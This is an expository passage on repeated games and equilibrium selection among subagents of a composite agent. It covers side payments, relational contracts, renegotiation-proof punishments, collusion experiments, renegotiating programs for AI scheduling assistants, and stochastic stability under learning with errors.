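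Green and Porter show that, given a long enough series of prices, an economist can consistently estimate both the trigger price and the length of the punishments without seeing what any firm produces. They also examine a simpler method, like the one Porter used for the railways, which sorts the weeks into normal and punishment periods. This method assumes that the switch between periods doesn't depend on the price, so it can't properly classify the weeks whose low prices set off the price wars. In their weekly example, these make up one week in fifty. If all of them were mistaken for punishment weeks, they would make up 10 percent of that group, enough to bias the estimate of prices during a price war. They would make up only 2.5 percent of the normal weeks if they were all counted there instead.

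## When side payments among subagents keep behaviour constant

If the pizza subagents could settle a lapse with money, an observer would have no phases to recover. Suppose each has a purse, and a coin is worth one unit of utility to whoever holds it. When the pepperoni lover misses a trip, it pays a fine the next day, and both go out that evening as usual, with no repair evening.

The fine has to be large enough to deter lapses and small enough that the pepperoni lover will pay it. Missing a trip gains one unit tonight, so a fine f due tomorrow deters it if δf ≥ 1. If refusing to pay would end all trips, the pepperoni lover would lose one unit an evening from then on, or 1/(1 − δ) in total, so any fine up to that amount is worth paying. Some fine meets both conditions whenever δ is at least 1/2, which is also the threshold for the grim trigger. With δ = 0.9, any fine from about 1.11 to 10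 works.

Suppose the pepperoni lover again forgets one trip in ten. With fines, the two subagents together average 3.9 units an evening, compared with 3.82 when they used repairs. The repair evening was also a payment, but it wasted a unit, because the pepperoni lover lost two and the mushroom lover gained only one. Someone who sees the trips but not the purses will now predict that both go out and be wrong one evening in ten. Knowing about earlier lapses won't improve the prediction.

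### Paying today what was promised for tomorrow

In *Relational Incentive Contracts*, Levin (2003) studied an employer and a worker who have no court to enforce their agreement. In each period the worker chooses how hard to work, both see a result, and the employer decides whether to pay the promised bonus. The parties keep such an agreement, called a relational contract, only because the relationship is worth more to them than what they could gain by breaking it. Levin showed that an optimal relational contract can often repeat the same terms in every period.

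The argument requires payoffs that are linear in money, so that moving a dollar from one party to the other changes how they divide their gains but not the total. Take δ = 0.9 and an agreement under which the worker's future is worth 20 after a good result and 10 after a bad one. Suppose a bad result also leads to a spell of idleness, which cuts the value of the pair's future from 30 to 25. They can start by dropping the idleness. After a bad result, the worker still gets 10, and the employer gets 20 instead of 15. The worker's incentives don't change, and the extra 5 can't weaken the employer's incentives because the employer does no hidden work.

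Next, they promise the worker a future worth 15 whatever the result and make up the difference in cash. After a good result the employer pays the worker 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and after a bad one the worker pays the employer 4.5. The worker is exactly as well off after each result as under the earlier terms, so works just as hard. The employer is willing to pay after a good result because the employer's future is now worth 15 instead of 10, which covers the 4.5. The worker is willing to pay after a bad result for the same reason. Since tomorrow begins with the same promises as today, they can use the same terms again.

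Watson (2021) explains in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that a promised continuation value and a payment today are in effect interchangeable at the rate δ. Watson also notes that inefficient equilibria remain possible. For example, if the worker never works and the employer never pays, neither gains by changing alone. Money allows subagents to sustain their best bargains with constant behaviour, but it doesn't lead them to choose one.

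### Payments when circumstances change

Levin's employer and worker face the same situation every period. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, let circumstances change from round to round, partly because of what the players do. They call the current circumstances the state. They prove that, for any discount factor, players who can pay each other can reach every equilibrium payoff with one simple kind of plan. (The equilibria they consider are those in which players respond only to what everyone has seen.)

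As long as all the players make the payments due, their behaviour is stationary, meaning that their actions depend only on the current state. A player who refuses to pay faces one round of punishment and can then pay to rejoin the arrangement. A payment before the first round determines how the players share the gains.

When the players can see each other's actions, one of Goldlücke and Kranz's methods for computing the normal phase treats them as a single decision maker that maximizes the sum of their payoffs, choosing only among actions the players can enforce. Money also settles the weights that Harsanyi's formula left open, because each subagent's gains count equally once they are measured in money, however the subagents divide them. This is about as close as subagents without a court can get to being one utility maximizer.

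Payments can even remove variation that has nothing to do with lapses. Goldlücke and Kranz give a lopsided prisoner's dilemma:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 4, 2 | −3, 6 |
| First defects | 5, −1 | 0, 1 |

The second player gains 4 by defecting, while the first gains only 1. Without payments, steady cooperation therefore needs a δ of at least 0.8. At δ = 0.7, the players can cooperate most of the time if they agree that the second player defects every fourth round, but then their choice depends on how long ago the second player last defected. If the first player instead pays the second about 2.14 each round, both can cooperate every time. Payments like this work for any δ of at least 1/2.

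A fine is harder to arrange when nobody knows who is to blame, as when the pizza subagents can't see each other's trips. Goldlücke and Kranz solve this by having players destroy money. Each subagent would have to destroy 2.5 units after every bad pizza. They would then go out every evening regardless of what had happened before, but their average payoff would be no higher than when they drew lots to decide whether to stop.

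### Payments that leave a trace

In Levin's main case, both parties see the result. If only the employer can judge the work, an employer that saved a bonus by reporting poor work would always report it. The penalty for poor work therefore has to destroy value instead of transferring it from the worker to the employer, and the best contract in Levin's model does this by ending the relationship.

Side payments can also fail to keep behaviour constant when one party can't tell what a payment costs the other. *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* (Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser, 2023) describes a model by Jin Li and Niko Matouschek in which only the firm knows how expensive it currently is to raise cash. When cash is expensive, the firm pays no bonus. The worker can't verify the reason, so effort falls a little each time this happens, while the bonus owed grows.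 When cash becomes cheap, the firm pays and effort returns to its high level. The cycle repeats forever, and the worker's effort at any time depends on how long ago the firm last paid.

### Power in place of money

Many subagents have nothing to pay with. *Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) studies a boss who has formal authority over which project to carry out and an employee who alone knows which projects are available. The employee's favourite is always available, but the boss's favourite is available only sometimes. For example, suppose each person's favourite is worth 3 to them and 2 to the other, the boss's favourite is available half the time, and a default project is worth nothing to either.

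At first, the boss lets the employee choose. The employee is supposed to pick the boss's favourite whenever it is available, but could gain 1 by pretending that it isn't. The boss can't offer a bonus, so he rewards the employee for picking it with more say in later decisions. If δ = 0.9 and the boss has promised the employee an average of 2.5 per round, picking the boss's favourite raises the promise to about 2.56, and not picking it lowers the promise to about 2.44. The difference of about 0.11 in every later round is worth exactly 1 today, which offsets the gain from pretending.

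The promise can't rise above 3, the most the employee can get per round. If the employee picks the boss's favourite six times in a row, the promise rises from 2.5 to about 2.94, and a lottery may then raise it to 3. The boss can keep a promise of 3 only by approving the employee's favourite in every round from then on. A run of the employee's own favourites lowers the promise and leads to an arrangement in which the employee may pick only the boss's favourite, and both get nothing when it isn't available. Li and colleagues prove that the relationship is certain to reach a permanent arrangement, and that each of these two has a positive probability. With other payoffs, it may also end with the boss choosing the default project forever.

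The employee in this equilibrium never lies, but can still lose power permanently if the boss's favourite project is unavailable too many times in a row, while an identical employee elsewhere gains full control. Li and colleagues use this to explain why similar firms organize themselves differently, even when one way performs worse.

If the boss and the employee can pay each other, the employee could choose the same project every time and compensate the boss in cash, because their favourite projects have the same total value of 5. Foerster and Habermacher (2025) find something similar in *Authority, communication, and internal markets*, which models a boss and an informed employee. Once the two can pay each other, the boss's decision about who should have authority maximizes the sum of their payoffs.

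### Routines and rising terms

In Chassang's *Building Routines* (2010), lasting differences arise instead because one partner doesn't know what cooperation looks like. A new plant manager wants a machine repaired but can't tell useful maintenance procedures from ones that only look like work. Useful procedures take effort and sometimes fail. If an unfamiliar procedure fails, the manager can't distinguish bad luck from shirking, and must sometimes withdraw for a while to deter shirking, which hurts both sides.

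Once a procedure succeeds, the manager knows it is real and can forgive later failures. Trying another would bring back the suspicion and the damaging withdrawals. In the 2008 version of the paper, Chassang proves that if two useful procedures differ only slightly in value, efficient partners stop experimenting after the first success. Partnerships that began identically can therefore settle permanently on different procedures, and some keep the worse one even though both partners know a better one exists.

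Cash would help here but probably wouldn't eliminate wasteful punishment. Chassang argues, without proving it, that some would remain because the manager wouldn't know how much the team values money relative to effort.

In *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray 2002), behaviour changes with the age of the relationship between an employer and a worker. The employer is bound by the current agreement, but the worker can take the wage and shirk. A reward late in the relationship deters shirking at every earlier date, so it is efficient to pay the worker late. If the two can set any wage and hours, every efficient agreement has the same terms from the second period on, the ones best for the worker. If pay must at least compensate for the effort in each period, the worker can't take a loss early in exchange for better terms later. Hours then rise period by period, with pay barely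 covering the effort, until the agreement reaches the worker's best terms. The more bargaining power the employer has at the start, the longer this takes.

Behaviour eventually becomes stable in all three models. Someone who arrived after the employee had gained full control, or after the maintenance team had found its procedure, could describe the pair with a single utility function that predicts its choices well. But that function might be wrong for another, identical pair.

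### What could serve as money inside an agent

Members of a firm or household can pay each other with money, but it is less clear what a person's conflicting motives, or the modules of an AI system, could use. A suitable currency would have to be worth a constant amount per unit to each subagent, and each would need enough of it. Paying it would also have to leave the agent's options unchanged.

In software, processor time is a natural candidate for side payments. But a module that gives up processor time in one round plans less carefully in the next, so the transfer may change what the whole system does. Extra processor time also tends to be worth less the more a module already has. Attention has the same drawbacks and is harder to divide. Modules could instead trade tokens redeemable for processor time, but this postpones the effect until a module redeems them.

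Control of the next decision is the side payment that subagents are most likely to have available. Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, observes that power and control become central in organizations where important actions have no price. In Li and colleagues' model, the employee's promised value works like a running balance of the control owed to the employee. It has an upper and a lower limit, and the relationship can get stuck at either.

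Suppose the pizza subagents also watch a film every evening. They normally settle on a documentary, but the pepperoni lover would prefer a comedy and the mushroom lover a thriller. They have no money, so a subagent that misses a trip lets the other choose the next film. Their dinners look the same as they did with fines, since both subagents go out on the evening after a lapse. But the pair watches a thriller after the pepperoni lover lapses, a comedy after the mushroom lover does, and a documentary otherwise, although the same films are on offer every evening. If giving up one choice of film isn't enough to deter a lapse, the subagent owes several, and an observer has to count how many remain to predict the next film.

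The pair's choice of dinner no longer depends on the past, but its choice of film does. Money avoids this because people can spend it on things outside the relationship. If subagents care only about what the whole agent does, they value a currency only because it eventually buys influence over the agent's choices. Spending it then changes those choices, and an observer who watches all of them will see the effects of past lapses.

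## Whether subagents renegotiate costly punishments

A fine moves coins from one pizza subagent to the other, so they never both want to cancel it. Without money, punishments often hurt both of them. Under the grim trigger, one missed trip ends all trips, and each subagent then gets 1 every evening instead of 2. The wronged subagent might propose that they overlook the lapse and resume the trips, and both would gain. But if the pepperoni lover expects this proposal, it gains an extra unit tonight by missing a trip and loses nothing later, so the threat doesn't deter it.

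Subgame perfection doesn't rule out such threats, because the players would have to cancel them together. Ray's lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006) illustrate the problem with a game that two players play twice:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| B | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, both playing B is an equilibrium, and so is both playing C. If the players can talk only at the start, they can agree to play A first, then B if both complied and C if not. Deviating gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so both comply and each gets 7 in total. If they can talk again before the second round, they will choose B whatever happened in the first. The threat of C then no longer deters deviation, and the best they can do is play B twice, for a total of 6 each.

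### Penance

A subgame-perfect equilibrium can prescribe different continuations after different histories. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in a paper also called *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, call the equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never all strictly prefer one of these continuations to another. The players then never all gain by acting as if the past had been different. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently proposed the same definition.

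The grim trigger fails this test, because both subagents prefer an average of 2 to an average of 1. The repair evening, on which the subagent that lapsed goes out alone, passes. It works as a penance, and two conditions must hold:

- Deterrence: a lapse gains 1 tonight and loses 2 tomorrow, so 2δ ≥ 1.
- Acceptance: refusing the penance gains 1 tonight but only postpones it, which costs 2 tomorrow, so again 2δ ≥ 1.

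Both conditions therefore require δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for the grim trigger. The other subagent gets 3 on the repair evening instead of 2, so it doesn't want to cancel it. With δ = 0.9, the average payoffs are (2, 2) in normal times and (1.8, 2.1) when the first subagent owes a penance, and neither pair is better for both subagents.

Early notes on renegotiation claimed that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could not survive it. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs with punishments that benefit the punisher. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989), a short reply, acknowledges that this result refuted the earlier claim.

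### Which bargains survive

Farrell and Maskin give a general condition for two players. Let v₁ and v₂ be the average payoffs in a bargain, both above the minmax payoffs. Write gⱼ(a) for player j's payoff from a pair of actions a, and cᵢ(a) for the most player i could get by responding as well as possible to the other player's action in a. Patient enough players can sustain the bargain in a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if, for each player i, there is a pair of actions aⁱ such that

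cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ,

where j is the other player. In words, there must be a way to punish each player that holds it below its share of the bargain, even if it resists, while the punisher gets at least its own share. The players use these actions for a number of rounds and then return to the bargain. The condition is also necessary, apart from borderline cases. Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), in *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found an error in the proof that it is sufficient and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. Van Damme's result for the prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on that proof.

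In the pizza game, the subagents punish the first subagent by having it go out while the second stays in. The first can then get at most 1 and the second gets 3, so the condition holds for every bargain that the folk theorem allows, including one that gives each subagent only 1.1. Even never going out passes the weak test, because it prescribes the same behaviour after every history and so has no two different continuations to compare.

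The test excludes more outcomes when punishing also hurts the punisher. In one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two firms without production costs choose how much to sell, and the price is 2 minus their total output. Together they can earn at most 1 per round. According to the folk theorem, patient firms can sustain any split of this that gives each a positive profit. If they can renegotiate, each must get more than 1/9. To punish a firm with a smaller share, the other would have to sell so much that its own profit would also fall below what the agreement gave it, and both would then want to end the punishment.

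A stronger test also compares the bargain with alternatives outside it. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is worse for everyone than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. For very patient pizza subagents, the bargains that pass are exactly the efficient ones. The two firms must still divide their profits efficiently during a punishment, so each needs more than a quarter of the total. But some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium for very patient players, including a version of the duopoly in which the firms choose prices. Farrell and Maskin also think the test may be too strict, because the alternative that disqualifies a bargain may not itself be credible.

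David Pearce proposed a different test in 1987. It allows punishments that hurt everyone, unless some other agreement would leave the players better off, even at its own worst moment, than they are during the punishment. Suppose the pizza subagents always act alike and δ = 0.9. After a lapse, both stay in for an evening, and after each such evening there is a one-in-nine chance of another. The expected loss is just enough to deter a lapse. Both subagents would rather skip the punishment, so this arrangement fails the weak test, but it passes Pearce's because any agreement that gets them to go out needs a threat at least as harsh.

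### When nobody can be punished alone

*Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has an efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test, provided the players are patient. The exceptions depend on coincidences in the payoffs. One is stone-scissors-paper with 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss or a draw. The players could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win. But however one player punishes the other, the punished player can get at least as much by resisting as the punisher gets. Their continuation payoffs are therefore always equal, so any punishment would hurt both. They are left with the 1/3 each that they get by choosing at random.

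The prison with a hundred thermostats has the same feature, because every prisoner's payoff is minus the shared temperature. If two possible futures have different payoffs, all the prisoners prefer the same one. A weakly renegotiation-proof norm must therefore lead to an equally good future after every history. A prisoner who turns the dial down then gets a cooler room now and loses nothing later, so they all choose 30. The norm of 99 degrees would collapse after the first deviation, because all hundred prisoners would rather skip the punishment round at 100. The norm also fails Pearce's test, because always choosing 30 is better than even the norm's best moments.

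Farrell and Maskin hesitate to apply their tests to more than two players, because a smaller group might renegotiate without the others. This risk matters less in the prison, where every group wants the same thing.

Under the weak test, there can be no evening on which it is certain that both of the pizza subagents who can't see each other's trips will go out. To make both go out, each must expect a better future after a good pizza than after a bad one, but then both want to ignore a bad pizza. Pearce's test would let them keep a shared punishment that was no harsher than necessary. Whether these subagents cooperate therefore depends on which account of renegotiation is right. The same question arises for the price wars in Green and Porter's cartels.

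An observer who knows that the subagents can renegotiate has reason to expect less waste, but still can't tell which efficient bargain they have chosen. The pair that uses penance also still behaves differently on the evening after a lapse.

Renegotiation can make behaviour vary even when nobody lapses. In another of Ray's examples, a lender decides which of two projects a borrower invests in. The lender earns the same from either, so it loses nothing by threatening to impose the worse one after a default. Suppose that a fixed penalty for default is enough to secure a loan of 100 in the last round, that the interest rate is 10 percent, and that the better project earns the borrower 22 percentage points more. The threat then supports loans of 120 in the second-last round, 144 in the third-last and 172.8 in the fourth-last. But if the worse project can take only 150, imposing it in the fourth-last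 round would hurt the lender too. The two would renegotiate, so in the fifth-last round the lender has no threat and the loan is only 100. Over a long relationship, the loan would therefore shrink for several rounds, jump back up and shrink again, without any default.

### Are bygones bygones?

All this assumes that players can agree to start afresh after a lapse and will then trust each other. Farrell and Maskin call the role of history delicate. If the past had no influence, no threat would work and nobody would cooperate. In their theory, past play can determine which player a continuation favours, but it can't bind the players to a continuation if they would all prefer to switch to another.

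The economist Geir Asheim gave a reason to distrust an offer to start afresh. Suppose an agreement calls for both subagents to stay in after a lapse, and the wronged one proposes that they resume their trips. The wronged subagent could stay in while the other goes out, and then insist on returning to the original agreement. Since both had departed from that agreement by renegotiating, neither would face punishment. Ramey and Watson (1999), in *Conditioning Institutions and Renegotiation*, argue that social conventions limit renegotiation because players can't freely reinterpret the labels attached to past events. If everyone around them calls a missed trip a breach, two subagents can't just agree that it wasn't one.

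Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested the theory on 346 students. Each pair played a pricing game with two periods. In the first, both got 60 if they chose high prices, but one could get 114 by undercutting with a medium price. In the second, matching high, medium or low prices paid 120, 90 or 30 each, and all three were equilibria. Undercutting gained a player 54. The threat of medium prices in the second period was too weak to deter it, since the player would lose only 30, but the threat of low prices was enough, since the player would lose 90. The theory predicted that players who could talk between the periods would agree on high prices in the second whatever had happened in the first, and so would fail to collude in the first.

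The students played ten games without talking, with a new partner each time. By the tenth, only 4 percent chose the high price in the first period. In the next ten games, some could chat only before each game, and others could also chat between the periods. With only the opening chat, high prices became less common until the seventeenth game, then recovered to 72 percent by the last. With both chats, high prices were more common and held steady, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

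Renegotiation weakened the punishments. Among students whose partner broke an agreement to choose high prices, 45 percent still chose the high price in the second period if they had only the opening chat, compared with 65 percent if they could chat again. Breaking an agreement was profitable on average in both groups, but 73 percent of the victims who could chat again told their partner off.

Cooper and Kühn suggest that the students kept their agreements to avoid being told off. The evidence is indirect. Of the 76 students with both chats, 56 never received a reprimand, and they broke only 2 percent of their agreements. The other 20 broke 49 percent of theirs, and reprimands didn't make them more reliable. In a follow-up experiment, students could renegotiate only by sending fixed messages, which left no room for insults. Renegotiating this way neither helped nor harmed collusion. That fits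 the explanation, but collusion had already mostly collapsed in the earlier version with fixed messages, so there was little left to lose.

The victim of a lapse loses almost nothing by reprimanding the offender, so it has little reason to cancel the reprimand. Subagents that can hurt each other this way can waive punishments that would also harm the punisher and still deter lapses. Subagents that are indifferent to reprimands need a punishment that benefits the punisher, such as a penance or a fine.

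### What happens when talks fail

Renegotiation-proofness doesn't specify what players would do if they couldn't agree. *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) models the bargaining itself. In every round, the players negotiate over how to play from then on, and they can pay each other. If the talks fail, they play that round the way their last agreement said they would in that case. What it prescribes may depend on how they behaved in earlier rounds, but not on how the talks broke down. The players can always agree to the best equilibrium that meets these conditions, and all such equilibria give the same total payoff.

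*An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2023) applies this to an employer and a worker. An effort of e lowers the worker's payoff by e² and raises the employer's by e + e², so together they gain e. Suppose that δ = 1/2 and that each gets half of whatever an agreement adds. After a round in which the worker made the agreed effort, it does no work if talks fail. Both gain by agreeing instead, and the worker's half brings its average payoff to 1/4. After a round in which the worker shirked, it works without pay if talks fail. A new agreement then adds nothing, and the worker averages 0.

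The difference is just enough to sustain an effort of 1/2. The worker makes this effort in every round, and only its pay depends on the past. The idle round that would follow failed talks never happens, but the prospect of it gives a worker who has made an effort a strong bargaining position. If failed talks led to an idle round whatever the worker had done before, the worker would have no reason to make any effort.

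Renegotiation can create waste as well as remove it. Here, bargaining again every round lowers the pair's total payoff. In Levin's model, they could use the whole gain from the relationship to motivate the worker, which would sustain an effort of 1 and double that payoff.

Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020), in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*, find a similar pattern in contracts that a court can enforce. In one example, the best contract calls for mild monitoring of the worker in the current period and intense monitoring afterwards. Each period the parties renegotiate to the same contract, which postpones the intense monitoring again. It would begin only if talks failed, so someone watching the workplace would never see it.

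### Programs that renegotiate

Programs that can read each other's code could renegotiate before they act. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting between their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own user's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

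A renegotiating program contains a default program and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If both programs' rules replace that outcome with the same improvement, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise, it plays its default. In the example, both programs could replace any clash with slot 3.

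DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will want to use some renegotiating program if two assumptions hold. Players must prefer to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff, and they must be certain that no program will treat theirs worse merely because it allows renegotiation. The players also submit their programs at the same time, so neither can see that the other is willing to renegotiate and respond with a more aggressive program. Subagents that interact repeatedly lack this protection, because one that has seen its partner cancel a punishment may expect the same next time.

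Under similar assumptions, each player can count on at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. For the two users this is 1 each, the same as they would get from slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that even repeated renegotiation can't guarantee more. Moving the meeting from slot 3 to slot 1 would help the first user without hurting the second, but the second user's assistant may still insist on slot 2.

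## Which equilibrium learning and random errors select

Subagents that can negotiate can agree to leave a wasteful bargain together. Many subagents, such as a person's habits or software modules that repeat whatever has worked before, can't make each other proposals. But subagents that learn from recent play and sometimes make mistakes can still drift from one equilibrium to another, and their mistakes make some equilibria more likely than others.

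### Counting errors

The usual example is the stag hunt, in which hunters need each other to catch a stag but can catch a hare alone. Suppose a composite has 100 subagents, and each meets a random partner every evening. A subagent that hunts stag gets 4 if its partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while one that hunts hare always gets 3. All-stag and all-hare are both equilibria, and every subagent prefers all-stag.

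The subagents now reconsider one at a time, in random order. With probability 1 − ε, a subagent picks whichever action would earn more against the other 99, and with probability ε it picks the other action by mistake. Stag earns more if at least 75 of the other 99 hunt stag. It therefore takes 75 errors to make stag the better choice when everyone hunts hare, but only 25 to make hare the better choice when everyone hunts stag. In the long run, all-hare is ((1 − ε)/ε)⁵⁰ times as common as all-stag, which is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ when ε is 10 percent. The composite spends nearly all its time at or near all-hare, the equilibrium that every subagent likes less.

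A state is stochastically stable if the process still spends a positive share of its time there as ε shrinks to zero. Foster and Young defined stability under continuing noise in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990) and showed that it differs from the older notions of a stable strategy and an attractor. Two 1993 papers applied the idea to the choice among equilibria. Mailath, Kandori and Rob found in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* that continuing mutations drastically reduce the number of equilibria that can last. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions*, people respond to incomplete information about what others did in the past, and when mistakes are rare they typically play one equilibrium almost all the time.

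With only two equilibria, we can compare how many errors it takes to move from each to the other. With more, we find, for each equilibrium, the set of routes leading to it from all the others that takes the fewest errors in total. The equilibrium with the lowest total is stochastically stable. The calculation grows quickly with the number of states. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (Wicks, 2012) gives an exact algorithm for it.

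### Maximizing what no subagent wants

In the stag hunt above, all mistakes are equally likely. Under a rule called log-linear learning, mistakes that lower a player's payoff more are rarer. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) describes the rule as one in which a random player reconsiders while the others repeat their last actions. That player picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the action's payoff and T is the amount of noise. If T = 1, a subagent facing a hare hunter picks stag about 5 percent of the time, because doing so lowers its payoff by 3, while one facing a stag hunter picks hare about 27 percent of the time, because that lowers its payoff by only 1.

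The long-run result is simple in potential games. These are games in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. For two subagents, the stag hunt has this potential:

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 1 | 0 |
| First hunts hare | 0 | 3 |

For example, a subagent that switches from stag to hare while its partner hunts hare gains 3, and the potential rises from 0 to 3. The economist Lawrence Blume showed that under log-linear learning, the long-run share of time in each cell is proportional to e^(potential/T). With T = 1, the pair hunts hare together 81 percent of the time and stag together 11 percent. With T = 0.5, the shares are about 98 and 2 percent. As T approaches zero, the share of time spent outside the cells with the highest potential also approaches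 zero.

An observer could predict this pair's behavior well by modeling it as a single, slightly error-prone agent with a simple, fixed utility function that gives 3 to hare, 1 to stag and 0 to a mismatch. This function ranks hare above stag, but both subagents prefer stag, since each gets 4 from hunting stag together and 3 from hunting hare.

*Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) calls the equilibrium with the highest potential efficient, but that equilibrium need not be Pareto efficient, as the stag hunt shows. In a single round of the pizza game, the potential is the number of subagents who stay in, so the pair acts as if it wanted to miss as many trips as possible. When all players have the same payoffs, as in the prison with the thermostats, the potential is their shared payoff, and learning of this kind leads them to the best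 outcome.

Many games have no exact potential, but *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that a nearby potential game still approximately describes their long-run behavior. Subagents that punish broken promises pose a harder problem because their game depends on history. *A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments* (2022) points out that it is unclear how to apply error counting to such games in general.

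### Dividing a surplus

Errors can also select a good outcome. In a separate model from 1993, Young considered two groups whose members repeatedly bargain over how to divide something. Each bargainer looks at a sample of past demands and usually makes the best demand against them, but occasionally errs. If the two demands add up to more than the total, both bargainers get nothing. Every full division can become a convention, but when errors are rare, the lasting one is close to the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal.

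Suppose two kinds of subagent divide nine coins. The first kind values x coins at x, and the second values y coins at √y. Errors upset a convention most easily when one side sometimes demands a coin too many. The other side then has to choose between insisting on its usual share, and sometimes getting nothing, and giving up one coin. This table shows how often the excessive demands must occur before each kind gives in:

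| Division | First kind gives in at | Second kind gives in at |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 and 3 | 17% | 18% |
| 7 and 2 | 14% | 29% |

The weaker side determines how stable the convention is. The division into 6 and 3 withstands errors up to 17 percent, more than either of the other divisions, and it also has the largest product of utilities, 6 × √3 ≈ 10.4. These figures apply when both kinds look at equally large samples. If one kind looks at more of the past, more errors are needed to mislead it, and it ends up with a larger share.

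A composite that divides coins this way is efficient, and its choices among divisions are coherent because it always picks the one with the highest product. Errors are counted the same way as in the stag hunt. The results differ because, in bargaining, the side that would lose the smaller fraction of its utility by conceding a coin gives in sooner, whereas in the stag hunt a hunter's risk depends on what happens if its partner doesn't turn up.

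### Where the errors come from

All these predictions depend on how likely errors are in each state. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) uses a game in which two players get 8 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the player who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 4. In a large population, about two-fifths of the players must err to leave the better equilibrium, and about three-fifths must err to leave the worse one. If errors are rare and equally likely in every state, the population therefore spends most of its time in the worse equilibrium.

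But if errors represent experiments, players who already get the highest payoff have little reason to make them. Bergin and Lipman let the error rate be ε near the worse equilibrium and ε^α near the better one. In a large population, errors select the better equilibrium if α is above 3/2. If ε is 1 percent, that means an error rate below 0.1 percent near the better equilibrium. In the stag hunt with 100 subagents, the gap between the two error rates has to be wider. If hare hunters err 10 percent of the time, errors select stag hunting only if stag hunters err less than about once in 730 decisions.

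They prove in general that, for any long-run outcome the learning process could have without errors, some choice of small error rates, varying from state to state, keeps the process as close to that outcome as one likes. Counting errors therefore gives a definite prediction only if one already knows something about how the errors arise. The rates must shrink at different speeds in different states to change which states are stochastically stable. A difference by a constant factor, such as two, is not enough.

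Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, prove that under one specific assumption about errors, the stochastically stable states are approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player does as well as possible. In their model, each player holds a belief about how the others behave, responds to it almost optimally, and periodically tests it against what it observes. A player replaces a belief that fails the test. It sometimes also replaces a belief that passes, but less often the more it expects to earn. A player that does this can adopt any belief, so it can upset an equilibrium on its own, and the worst-off player is the most likely to do so.

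In the stag hunt, this rule favours stag, since 4 is more than 3. If one player explores more than the others at the same payoff, the process favours equilibria that give that player a higher payoff. The result covers repeated games in which players remember a fixed number of past rounds. A longer memory never lowers the worst-off player's own estimate of its payoff in the selected equilibria. For a composite agent, the selected arrangement may include punishments, so the agent's behaviour can depend on its recent past even though the arrangement was selected by a single criterion, the lowest payoff among the subagents.

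### How long selection takes

Subagents that will eventually hunt hare nearly all the time may take very long to switch to it. Suppose 100 subagents start by all hunting stag, and each reconsiders about once an evening. With an error rate of 10 percent, they keep hunting stag for about 26 years on average, and with 5 percent, for more than 11 million years. According to a comment on *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, less noise increases the share of time that a system spends in the favoured equilibrium, but the system takes exponentially longer to reach it. When the switch takes that long, what an observer sees depends more on where the subagents start than on which state is stochastically stable.

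Sandholm notes in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, a survey with the same title as Foster and Young's paper, that a large population's behaviour stays close to a deterministic path over a limited period. This path follows the average direction of change from the population's starting point.

Waiting times are much shorter if each subagent deals with only a few others, as the economist Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose the 100 subagents are arranged in a ring and each hunts only with its two neighbours. A subagent with one neighbour hunting stag and the other hunting hare gets an average of 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so it switches to hare. One mistake can therefore spread around the whole ring, and with a 5 percent error rate the subagents will abandon the stag within days.

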